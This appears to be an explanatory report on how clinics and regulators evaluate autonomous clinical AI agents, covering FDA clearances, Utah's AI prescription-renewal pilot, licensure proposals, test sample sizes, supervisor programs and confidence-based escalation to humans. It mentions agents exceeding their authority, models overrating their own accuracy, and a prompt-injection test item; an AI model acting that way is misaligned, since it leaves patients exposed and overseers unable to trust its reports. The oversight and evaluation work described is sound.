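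The American exemption gives suppliers a reason to put a clinician in the loop whether or not the clinician helps. If a doctor can review the software's recommendations, the software may avoid FDA review, and nobody has to show that doctors catch its mistakes. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes the legal scholar Nicholson Price's objections to this reliance on clinicians. He argues that most lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI, and that they often fail to spot flawed models even when they have explanations. He wants the FDA to test systems with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples afterwards. His evidence is a good reason to test the reviewer, but it doesn't establish that a given system is safe without one.

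### The 2018 decision on diabetic retinopathy

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device it allowed to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can blind people with diabetes.

The evidence came from a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. The researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary-care sites. Staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs after a short training. The researchers compared the system's results with the judgements of a specialist reading centre, which used more detailed images. They decided in advance that the system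 had to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease (sensitivity) and correctly clear at least 82.5% of the others (specificity).

Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system detected 173 of them (87.4%). It cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). After an adjustment for the extra high-risk patients in the sample, the published figures are 87.2% and 90.7%. Both exceed the thresholds, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could have been below 85%. The system would have failed if the researchers had required the lower end of the interval to reach 85%. Passing that test at the same observed sensitivity would have taken roughly 900 patients with more than mild disease, instead of 198.

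The permission covered only adults aged 22 or over without an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only photographs from one model of camera. It excluded pregnant women, people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, and people who had had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. The system could only refer the patient to an eye specialist or recommend another screening in 12 months. It missed about one in eight patients with the disease. The disease usually progresses slowly, so the next screening gave another chance to find it, but a later check would not protect a patient who has already taken the wrong dose.

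The decision shows how evaluation can change the legal minimum. The maker agreed thresholds in advance, ran the trial in the places where clinics would use the system, and submitted the results to a regulator, which then removed the human check for specified patients and a specified action. The maker couldn't drop the human reader on its own judgment of the results, and neither can a clinic, however good its own results are.

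The FDA has since cleared other systems that screen for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician reading the image, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In September 2026 the company UpDoc obtained the first clearance for a language model that deals directly with patients, according to a headline in 2 Minute Medicine's *Utah launches first-in-nation pilot for autonomous artificial intelligence prescription renewals*. Device law still suits agents with broad duties poorly. TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025) presents work by Freyer, Gilbert and colleagues, who argue that regulators designed the law for narrow products that stay the same after sale and keep a human in charge. A trial of one fixed task, like the retinal trial, can't cover an agent that reads records, writes messages and orders tests in an order it chooses.

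### Whether federal law requires a human prescriber

Since January 2026, Utah has let an agent from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions under a waiver of state rules. The legal scholars Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen and the physician Ravi Parikh argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026 that the arrangement may break federal law in two ways.

One concerns the device rules. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants Utah to suspend its programme, quotes the article's view that the tool "should probably be considered a device". Gerke adds, in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, that the tool doesn't appear to have gone through FDA review before launch, which a device would typically need even for a pilot.

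The federal drug statute requires a prescriber to authorise refills, and describes the prescriber as a "practitioner licensed by law". Gerke reads these words as meaning a licensed human physician, not an AI tool. In support, she cites the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill that would amend the statute to let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill gives her reading only limited support, because legislators also introduce bills to clarify uncertain law. It will lapse when the new Congress sits in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

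The opposing argument is that states regulate the practice of medicine, and the federal statute leaves it to them to decide who holds a licence. States have used this power to let nurse practitioners prescribe, for example, without waiting for Congress to rewrite the drug law. On this view, a state that allows an agent to renew medicines is deciding who may practise. Doctronic's claim that its product "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow", quoted by Aaron and Robertson (2026) in *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, fits this argument. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds a practical case, calling the pilot a measured step and pointing to the shortage of providers and the cost of getting a renewal.

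The argument from state power is plausible about who counts as a practitioner, but Utah has waived rules for the agent rather than licensed it, so the agent has no licence that could satisfy the federal wording. Gerke says in the University of Illinois account that state waivers don't automatically make unproven technology lawful at the federal level. Even a full state licence would leave open whether the agent is a device subject to FDA review. A surgeon's licence doesn't exempt the surgeon's robot from that review, and in the retinopathy decision the agency treated software that replaces a clinician's judgement as a device.

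No court ruling or FDA decision has settled the matter, according to the sources that discuss it, and the FDA had taken no enforcement action when Gerke and her co-authors wrote. A clinic shouldn't treat that as permission, because the agency could act later. Outside a state programme, the cautious minimum is for a licensed prescriber to authorise every renewal, whatever the agent's score. A pharmacist may be the best person to catch a harmful renewal, but can authorise renewals only where state law allows it. Elsewhere, the clinic also needs a prescriber's signature.

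### Licensing AI as clinicians are licensed

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed in 2025 that regulators treat generative AI in health care like a human clinician, who needs a licence and supervision. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel developed the idea for autonomous systems in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (*JAMA*, April 2026). Bergman explains the steps in an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health-policy institute.

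The system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three stages of the exams that American doctors take, and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision in the clinic that wants to use it, where human clinicians would review a set number of its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for a defined scope of work in that setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing. The licence would last one or two years, with continuous monitoring. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, and its certification would bind the states.

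The proposal suits agents better than a single approval before sale, because it tests the system where it will work and makes the permission expire. Its main weakness is that each stage may provide less evidence than it seems to. Language models have done well on the medical exam's questions since 2023, so the exam will exclude few of them, and it doesn't test whether an agent detects that a record is incomplete. The value of the supervised stage depends on how many cases the clinicians review and how many errors they catch. Even if they found no errors in 300 cases, the agent's error rate could still be 1%, and that assumes they missed none.

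The comparison with doctors is also weak after the licence is issued, because a doctor changes slowly, while a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, make the general point that evaluation at fixed moments suits updateable systems badly, and they find oversight standards and limits on autonomy for agents unclear. A yearly renewal would come too late for an update made in the second month, so a workable licence would have to name the version it covers and require a new test after significant changes. A doctor who misreads a drug interaction also puts only their own patients at risk, but the same fault in a licensed agent could reach every clinic that uses it on the same day.

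The proposal also reopens the dispute over state power, since states now license clinicians but would lose the power to decide whether an AI system is competent. Bergman would set a federal minimum of competence and leave scope of practice, supervision and enforcement to the states. Bressman thinks federal inaction is producing a patchwork of state rules that serves nobody well, and more than 250 state bills were under consideration at the time of the interview. But a federal office needs a statute, and Freyer, Gilbert and colleagues regard licensing-style regulation as a long-term option. They think voluntary approval pathways based on performance data from real use are more realistic in the medium term.

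Bergman advises health systems to validate every tool on their own patients rather than wait for Congress. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program for predicting dangerous infections, as an example where the vendor's good results did not guarantee good performance elsewhere.

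## Measuring how often the agent acts correctly

The clinic's own test should measure each action class separately. Suppose the agent attempts 1,000 test actions and gets 99% right. If 950 were bookings, all correct, and the other 50 were dose changes, then all ten errors were in dose changes. The overall error rate of 1% would hide a 20% error rate in the most dangerous class.

### Designing the test

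The clinic should draw its test cases at random from requests like those the agent will receive, such as all renewal requests from the past three months, including the incomplete and confusing ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that an agent with no errors on one population of cases could have any error rate on another, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. If the agent makes errors only on requests from patients with kidney disease, and the test includes almost none of these requests, the agent can pass and still handle every one of them incorrectly.

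A random sample may contain few difficult cases. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, which tested a language model that reads patients' records in England's National Health Service (NHS) and flags unsafe prescribing. From a pool of 200,000 patients, they selected 100 who met a recognised warning sign, 100 similar patients who didn't, and another 100 without warning signs to include simpler cases. The average error rate in such a sample doesn't represent all patients. To estimate its overall error rate, a clinic using this method should weight each group's error rate by that group's share of real requests.

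The clinic also has to define success before it sees any results. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding whether an agent is fit for a particular workflow. It scores each run as a success or failure by a rule fixed in advance, which can require a sound process as well as a correct answer. In its example, an agent reads an intensive-care record and decides whether the patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the patient's usual creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function), the time of the scan and the later results, check for long-term dialysis, apply the clinical criteria and cite its evidence. An agent that skipped these steps and answered "no" could be right by luck and still get the next patient wrong. For a renewal, the clinic might count a success only if the decision is right and the agent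 also opened the correct chart, read the latest kidney test and checked for interactions.

The record of the process also helps explain failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error entered 18% of the way into the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An AI model did the tracing, and most of the runs involved answering research questions, so the percentages may not hold for a clinic. One further run reached the correct answer by a faulty procedure, and a test of answers alone would have passed it.

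However, a process rule can be too strict. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that fixed scoring rules may reject valid alternative ways to complete a task. For example, an agent should not fail because it learned the kidney result from a hospital letter instead of the laboratory system. The rule should require only the checks whose absence could harm someone.

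### Finding a reference answer

Someone who does not review the agent's work and has not seen its answer should decide what the right action was. In the NHS study, an experienced clinician judged each case with the system's output in view, and agreed with the system on whether the patient had a prescribing problem in 95.7% of cases. But when Normand and colleagues ran the system ten times on the same patients, its answers varied so much that they would have expected agreement of only about 87.8%. They take the 7.9-point gap as the minimum amount by which seeing the output biased the clinician towards the system's answer. The calculation is rough, but a bias of that size would make it impossible to tell whether an agent is right 98% or 99% of the time. Because reviewers also see the agent's answers, the rate at which they approve its actions does not measure its accuracy.

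Old records are also a poor source of correct answers. Normand and colleagues compared past medication reviews that staff had coded as finding a problem with those coded as finding none. Patients' medicines had changed within three months after 30.8% of the reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of the others, so the codes gave almost no information about who had needed a change.

A better reference comes from people who judge the case without seeing the agent's answer. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from real requests that doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions as appropriate or harmful, with an average of three ratings per action. The clinic could do this on a smaller scale by having two pharmacists from another practice decide each renewal separately and a third settle disagreements. It should also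 keep some cases in reserve because, as Chatrath and colleagues stress, once the developer has adjusted the agent in response to its mistakes on a set of cases, only fresh cases can show whether the new version meets the target.

### Shadow running

Past records leave out much of what happens in a working day, such as a laboratory connection failing at noon. In shadow running, the agent makes decisions on live requests, but a human does the work without seeing those decisions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes a setup in which the agent reads real inputs while the software blocks everything the agent tries to write, send or order. The pharmacist renews the prescription as usual, and the clinic later compares the pharmacist's decision with the agent's.

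In a silent trial, medical researchers run a model on real patients but hide its output from clinicians. In the trial reported in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a model at a London children's hospital predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024, and the researchers compared its predictions with the actual stays. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a similar arrangement in the NHS. Radiologists couldn't see the AI system's findings, so the findings couldn't mislead them or delay anyone's care.

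A renewal has no outcome like length of stay to compare against, so the clinic has to compare decisions. In *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025), a person decides each task without seeing the AI's decision, and the score is the share of tasks on which the two agree. If the score falls below the target, the system goes back to its developers. This method treats the human as always right. If the pharmacist and the agent overlook the same kidney result, the renewal counts as a success, and if only the pharmacist errs, it counts as a failure. The clinic's independent panel should therefore judge every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. If the pharmacist and the agent disagree on 20 of 500 renewals, the panel might review those 20 and 100 of the other 480.

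Shadow running also reveals problems in the surrounding workflow. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, lists missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless escalations, and corrections that employees make unnoticed. For example, a receptionist may have been fixing out-of-date pharmacy details every morning for years. Without those corrections, the agent would send prescriptions to the old addresses.

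Shadow running can't show what would have followed from the agent's decisions, because they aren't carried out. If the agent would have asked a patient about dizziness, nobody learns the answer, and every later step is guesswork. Chatrath and colleagues similarly say that saved runs are enough when a person accepts or rejects finished work, but that testers have to run the agent and the people together if people step in partway, because each intervention changes what the agent does next. Developers often use AI models to play the patient, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports that simulated users behave differently from real people. The steps that depend on a patient's reply therefore remain uncertain until a cautious release.

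A vendor may tell the clinic that its product has "passed a silent trial". McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, value these trials as local evidence of performance, equity and safety, and consider the lack of such evidence a major gap in knowledge about medical AI. But *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that no formal guidelines exist for running them. The review found huge variation in how researchers run the trials and what they measure, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). The clinic should ask how many cases there were, who judged them, and whether the judges had seen the system's output. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) places silent testing after checks on outside records and before controlled workflow studies and monitoring in use,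 so even a sound trial is one stage of several.

### How many cases are enough

If the agent makes no errors in a test, the clinic can calculate the highest error rate that would still be plausible. An agent with a true error rate of *p* gets through *n* independent cases without an error with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

When an agent makes no errors in a test, the exact binomial upper bound on its error rate, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which the chance of seeing no errors would be 5%. If the error rate were 1%, the chance of 299 error-free cases in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. So 299 error-free cases show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 error-free cases. The "rule of three" approximates the bound as 3 divided by the number of error-free cases.

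Errors raise the requirement quickly.

| Errors found in the test | Cases needed to show an error rate below 1% | Cases needed to show an error rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

At two minutes a case, one reader needs about 10 hours to read 299 cases and about 100 hours to read 2,995. If the clinic makes 20 dose changes a day, it needs 15 working days of shadow running to collect 299 cases and 150 to collect 2,995.

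A shorter test can miss rare errors. Kaur calculates that a system with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers in 520 cases 59.4% of the time. The clinic could therefore see no errors in 520 dose changes and still be far from showing that the error rate is below 0.1%. But Kaur argues against dismissing small tests altogether, because 520 cases without an error are strong evidence against an error rate of 1%.

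When the agent makes errors, the clinic should compare its target with the lower confidence bound on the success rate. If the agent gets 495 of 500 past renewals right, its observed success rate is 99%, but the true rate could be as low as 97.9%. Chatrath and colleagues apply a rule that an arrangement qualifies only if the lower bound reaches the target, so this agent would qualify for a target of 97% but not 99%.

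The rule also fails many good agents when the test is small. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit of 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without an error. If the clinic instead uses 2,000 cases and allows up to 12 errors, the same agent passes about 79% of the time, and the evidence required is no weaker. The clinic should fix the number of cases and the allowed errors in advance. If it keeps adding cases after a failure until the agent passes, the 95% confidence level no longer applies.

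Testing alone can't establish that very rare errors are absent. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes 29,956 error-free cases, or about six years of the clinic's dose changes, and the agent's model would change many times before then. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, people have to rely mainly on other kinds of evidence. For example, the clinic could block any dose above a set maximum with a fixed rule, which staff can check directly.

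### Repeated runs and patients with several medicines

These numbers hold only if the cases are independent. Suppose the clinic's 299 renewals are for 30 patients with about ten medicines each. If the agent misreads one patient's kidney function, it may get several of that patient's renewals wrong, so the clinic learns less from ten renewals for one patient than from ten for different patients.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per patient and *ρ* is how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 to 1. With ten cases per patient and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 299 renewals count as about 157 independent ones. If none has an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.9% instead of 1%. If each patient's renewals were either all correct or all wrong, the clinic would have only 30 independent cases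 and a limit of about 9.5%. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate and recommends modelling the dependence directly where it matters. The clinic can avoid the problem by testing one renewal per patient, though it must then give more weight to patients with many medicines, who send more requests.

Published work often counts the wrong unit. *The silent trial*, a study of an AI tool for kidney scans, treated several ultrasounds of the same patient as independent samples. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. The company drew five answers to each of 328 test prompts and reported that four prompts had harmful answers, but didn't report how many answers were harmful. A reader therefore can't work out how often a single answer was harmful, which is the rate a user would experience.

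Running the same case again adds no new patient either, so Chatrath and colleagues keep all runs of a case together as one observation. Repeated runs are still useful because they measure whether the agent handles the same case the same way each time. If an agent succeeds on 90% of single runs and its failures are independent, it succeeds on eight runs in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ = 0.43). If it always fails the same tenth of the cases, the figure stays at 90%. Both agents have the same single-run score, but the first can fail on any patient, whereas the clinic may be able to identify the cases the second fails and send them to a person.

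Real systems can be quite inconsistent. Normand and colleagues ran their system ten times per patient and scored each run from 0 to 1. The average gap between a patient's best and worst scores was 0.55. Patients the system had flagged at first were flagged again in 96.4% of reruns, but those it had cleared stayed clear in only 62.9%. Inconsistency adds up over repeated renewals. If an agent gets 99% of renewals right and its failures are independent, about 11% of patients who renew monthly will have at least one error in a year.

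A practical scheme is to run every test case five times and count it as a success only if all five runs succeed. Cases with mixed results are worth examining because they often show which kinds of request are ambiguous to the agent.

### When supervision changes the result

An agent's error rate depends on the rules around it and on whether a person is available when it gets stuck. At Duke University, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) measured both effects in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*. They tested five language models with a supervisor program that applies 15 fixed rules to every answer. The rules check whether the model has filled in a structured summary of its answer, looked up the right patient, exceeded its authority (for instance by giving a patient a specific dose) or acted despite missing information, and whether its advice becomes more specific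 when information is removed.

When an answer breaks a rule, the supervisor usually asks the model to repair it, up to twice, and escalates the case if that fails. If the model looked up the wrong patient, the supervisor blocks the answer immediately because the researchers consider such errors irreversible.

They ran the arrangement with and without the handoff, in which the software replaced blocked and escalated answers with a message telling the user to consult a clinician. Without the handoff, the original answers went through. Each model faced 200 synthetic scenarios covering eight kinds of harm and 200 derived from hospital records. The table shows results for the synthetic set, with the supervisor's fullest repair procedure in use.

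| Model | Answers breaking a rule, no supervisor | With supervisor, handoff on | Answers delivered with handoff on | With supervisor, handoff off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 6.5% | 1.0% | 99.5% | 1.0% |

With the handoff on, the five models look almost equally safe, but the supervisor withheld nearly half of Qwen's answers. In practice, someone would have to deal with those patients. Without the handoff, about half of Qwen's answers broke a rule, while Gemma's answers broke rules as often as they did with it. The weaker models often couldn't repair their answers. Qwen, for example, frequently failed to produce the structured summary that the repair step needs.

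A larger test used Llama 70B on 2,935 scenarios from three hospital sites. With detection and repair, the violation rate was 0.0% with the handoff on and 2.4% with it off (published interval 1.9% to 3.0%). But the scenarios came from only 645 patient encounters. If all scenarios from the same encounter had the same outcome, the interval would be roughly 1.5% to 3.9%.

The low figures with the handoff on are also partly due to how violations are defined. A violation is a breach of the supervisor's own rules, and a message that says "consult your healthcare provider" breaks hardly any of them. To test this, the researchers had an emergency physician judge 50 outputs from the larger test without knowing the supervisor's verdicts. Of the 30 answers that the supervisor had allowed, the physician rated five as potentially harmful, including two as potentially catastrophic. All five involved faulty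 clinical reasoning, such as a misread laboratory result, which the rules don't cover. With only 30 answers and one physician, the true share of allowed answers that are potentially harmful could be anywhere from about 7% to 34%.

Four of the five models in the table are small and the fifth dates from 2025, so their rates are weak evidence about the agents a clinic might buy now. How the model and the handoff interact matters more than the rates. If the clinic's pharmacist goes home at six, the evening arrangement is a different system from the daytime one and needs its own test.

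### Testing behaviour: VITAL's drug-trial cases

The Duke rules check individual answers, while *VITAL* sets out tests for an agent's whole course of action in five areas: planning, tool use, information retrieval, coordination between agents, and interaction with people. It applies them to four uses of agents in drug development. For each use, it calculates a risk score that determines how much testing is needed. The score multiplies a rating of the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10 by factors for how hard its actions are to reverse, how hard its reasoning is to follow, and how directly it affects patients.

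| Use of the agent | Risk score | Examples of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing how common a disease is and how doctors treat it | 10.0, high | Compare results with reference analyses, repeat runs, supply malformed data, try to inject hostile instructions |
| Ranking hospitals as trial sites | 6.9, moderate | Remove or contradict some data and see whether the ranking holds, compare with past choices |
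| Forecasting recruitment and suggesting remedies | 11.7, high | Predict past periods from earlier data, count false and missed alarms, check whether it blames the right cause |
| Weighing up trial designs | 30.4, very high | Verify the calculation tools separately, check whether it presents a design as the only best one when that depends on subjective weights |

The clinic could use many of these tests directly. It could delete the latest kidney test from some charts, enter two conflicting doses in others, and check whether the agent stops to ask. It could also run the agent on last year's renewals and check whether it flags the patients who later had to stop the drug. *VITAL* calls for organisations to set acceptance criteria before testing, but the clinic still has to choose the criteria for a renewal agent.

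The risk score is less dependable than the tests. Its factors are illustrative, and when the researchers tried a milder set, three of the four uses dropped to a lower risk category and the middle two swapped places in the ranking. For the clinic, a separate rule gives a firmer answer by placing any agent that takes actions that directly affect patient care in the critical category, whatever its score.

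### How good scores mislead

The 95.7% accuracy in the NHS study measured only whether the system detected that a patient had a prescribing problem. The system flagged all 206 patients who had one and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who didn't. But it identified all the problems correctly in only 121 of the 206, and proposed the right remedy in 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly didn't flag, the system was fully right for 130 of 277 patients, or 46.9%. The study used an open model from August 2025, so newer ones may do better, but the difference between the two figures comes from how strictly each one defines success.

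An experienced clinician judged that 48.3% of the system's failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure, advice to stop a heart drug immediately, was potentially severe. A success rate counts that failure the same as a trivial one, so Chatrath and colleagues allow for a separate limit on severe events. The clinic might accept a 2% error rate for renewals overall but require that severe errors stay below 0.1%. Showing that they do would take 2,995 cases without a severe error.

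Many severe errors are things the agent didn't do. In the NOHARM test, 20 language models and four clinical tools gave answers that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A grader who reads only what the agent proposed can easily miss omissions, so someone has to list the necessary actions before grading starts.

Test cases are also often easier than real ones. Normand and colleagues cite a review in which only 5% of studies of language models in medicine used real patient data. The NOHARM researchers wrote 1,000 variants of their cases, changing details that should not affect the right recommendation, and every model did worse on them. Scores also fall for patients with complicated records. In the NHS study, the average score was 0.83 for patients taking up to four medicines and 0.65 for those taking 15 or more. A clinic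 that tests mostly on patients taking one or two medicines will overestimate how well its agent performs for the patients most likely to be harmed.

A test can miss errors caused by information the agent never receives if the grader doesn't have that information either. The NHS system had access only to coded entries, not doctors' written notes, and the clinician who graded it used the same record. If a note explained that a specialist had stopped a drug on purpose, the system could have advised restarting it, and the clinician could have marked that advice correct. For at least some test cases, the clinic's panel should therefore have more information than the agent, including the written notes and the pharmacy's dispensing record, and should phone a few patients to ask what they actually take.

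Normand and colleagues also left out 23 of their 300 patients because the data were poor or insufficient. That is reasonable for studying a model's reasoning, but the clinic's agent will receive requests from such patients every day. The clinic's test should include them, and when a record has too little information for anyone to decide safely, the correct action is to pass the case to a human.

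## Deciding which cases go to a human

An agent that gets 95% of prescription renewals right makes 50 errors in 1,000. The clinic would like its pharmacist to read only those 50, but nobody knows in advance which they are. The clinic therefore needs a routing signal, a score it can see before the action takes effect, which tends to be lower when the agent is wrong. The usual choice is the agent's stated confidence. In threshold escalation, the clinic picks a cut-off, say 90%. Renewals with confidence below the cut-off go to the pharmacist, and the rest go ahead.

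How much human review helps depends on how well the signal used to choose cases picks out the errors. Suppose agents A and B each make 50 errors in 1,000 prescription renewals, so an accuracy test would rate them as equal. For each agent, a pharmacist reviews the 200 renewals with the lowest confidence and corrects 80% of the errors among them. If agent A's confidence is informative, those 200 might contain 45 errors. The pharmacist corrects 36 of them, and 14 errors get through. If agent B's confidence is no better than chance, its 200 contain about ten errors. The pharmacist corrects eight, and 42 get through. To get agent B down to 14 errors, the pharmacist would have to review 900 renewals.

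### Setting the threshold from costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best threshold from two costs. If the agent acts with probability *p* of being right, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. If it escalates, the cost is the reviewer's time. The two are equal at

threshold = 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

If a review takes a clerk two minutes and a misbooked visit takes ten minutes to sort out, the agent should book without review only when its confidence is above 1 − 2/10, or 80%. At 85% confidence, fixing mistakes would take an average of 1.5 minutes per booking, which is less than a review. At 70%, it would take three minutes, so the booking should go to the clerk. If the clinic considers a wrong dose 1,000 times as bad as a two-minute review, the threshold for dose changes is 99.9%. Confirming that level of accuracy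 takes about 3,000 error-free cases, so the clinic should keep reviewing every dose change.

The formula assumes that the reviewer is always right and that the agent is well calibrated, meaning that it is right on 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%. If the agent's confidence is ten points too high, an 80% threshold works like a 70% one, and too many errors go through.

Models often overrate their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a comment is toxic. Each model made a prediction and then chose either to act on it or to escalate. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%), the model behaved as if it were more accurate than it was.

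The models also had very different built-in thresholds for acting. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its chance of being right passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano held back until about 91%. Telling a small Qwen model that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating raised its share of correct choices between the two only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%. After training on worked examples of how to weigh these outcomes, the model made almost no mistakes when each case included an estimate of how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Without that estimate, which a clinic rarely has for an individual patient, the trained model's score dropped to about 84%.

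The clinic should therefore not rely on the agent to judge when to ask for help. It can record the agent's confidence, use separate software to send cases below a confidence threshold to a human, and set that threshold from evaluation results.

### Choosing the threshold from saved cases

In September 2026, Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, published a method for deciding which cases go to a human, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY). It only requires that the agent be right more often when its confidence is higher, so the confidence doesn't have to be calibrated.

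The tester runs the agent once on a set of representative cases, saves each answer, its confidence, and whether it was right, and then splits the cases at random into a development half and a held-out half. On the development half, the tester tries every possible confidence threshold and picks the least expensive one that meets the reliability target, usually the one that sends the fewest cases to a human. This needs no new runs because changing the threshold changes only who looks at each saved answer.

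The tester then freezes the threshold and checks whether the lower confidence bound on the held-out half reaches the target. If it doesn't, the tester can't try again on the same cases.

The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

where *c* is the share of cases handled without review, *a* is the success rate among those cases, and *h* is the success rate among the reviewed cases.

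The researchers tested the method on 16 AI systems with 750 audits of hospital records, split into halves of 375 and including the question about kidney injury after a CT scan. The possible answers were yes, no, not enough data, and medically ambiguous. Nobody reviewed the escalated cases, so the researchers assumed that *h* was 90%. The table compares two systems at a reliability target of 76%, using values of *a* derived from the published reliability figures.

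| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, development half | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Cases sent to review, held-out half | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Cases handled without review (*c*) | 70.4% | 60.8% |
| Success rate without review (*a*) | 83.7% | 78.1% |
| Assumed success rate with review (*h*) | 90% | 90% |
| Reliability together (*R*) | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lower confidence bound on *R* | 82.6% | 79.7% |

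For Sonnet 5, the formula gives 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.856. For GPT-5.4, it gives 0.608 × 0.781 + 0.392 × 0.90 = 0.828. Both lower bounds are above 76%, so both arrangements qualify.

The two models' accuracy differs by one case out of 375, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review. On 1,000 cases, that is 96 extra reviews, or more than three hours at two minutes each. Sonnet 5 needs less review because its confidence scores better separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If you pick one right and one wrong answer at random, Sonnet 5 gives the right one higher confidence about 68% of the time, against 60% for GPT-5.4. A coin toss would score 50%, so neither signal is strong. Across the 16 systems, this measure had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.12), so a vendor's accuracy score is a poor guide to how much review its agent will need.

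The gap between the two systems depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. If reviewers were always right, Sonnet 5 would need 25.6% of its cases reviewed and GPT-5.4 27.2%. If they were right 80% of the time, the figures would be 41.6% and 68.8%. The gap also narrows to 5.3 points (41.6% against 46.9%) if an answer counts as a success only when the agent avoided serious faults in its procedure. Sonnet 5 needs less review under each of these assumptions, but a clinic shouldn't expect the ten-point gap to carry over to its own work.

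### Why some arrangements did not qualify

GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of its cases to review, the lowest share of any system, and was the only one of the 16 that failed to qualify at 76%. Its estimated reliability on the held-out half was 76.2%, but the lower bound was 72.5%. Because so few cases went to review, even perfect reviewers would have raised the lower bound only to about 73.6%.

The system's accuracy on the development half was 75.7%, tied for the best of the 16. On the held-out half, with a looser threshold that let through all but four cases, it was right about 71% of the time. Light review had seemed sufficient because the development half overstated the system's accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues calculate that it would have qualified with about 32% of its cases under review.

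Gemini-3.1-Pro's stated confidence took only five distinct values across the 750 cases, which left few places to put a threshold. One threshold sent about a third of the cases to review and qualified for a target of 71%. For the 76% target, the system qualified on the development half only by sending every case to a human, which saves no labour. On the held-out half, the threshold that sent about a third of cases to review had a lower bound of 80.8%, which would have been enough for the 76% target, but the choice had already been fixed.

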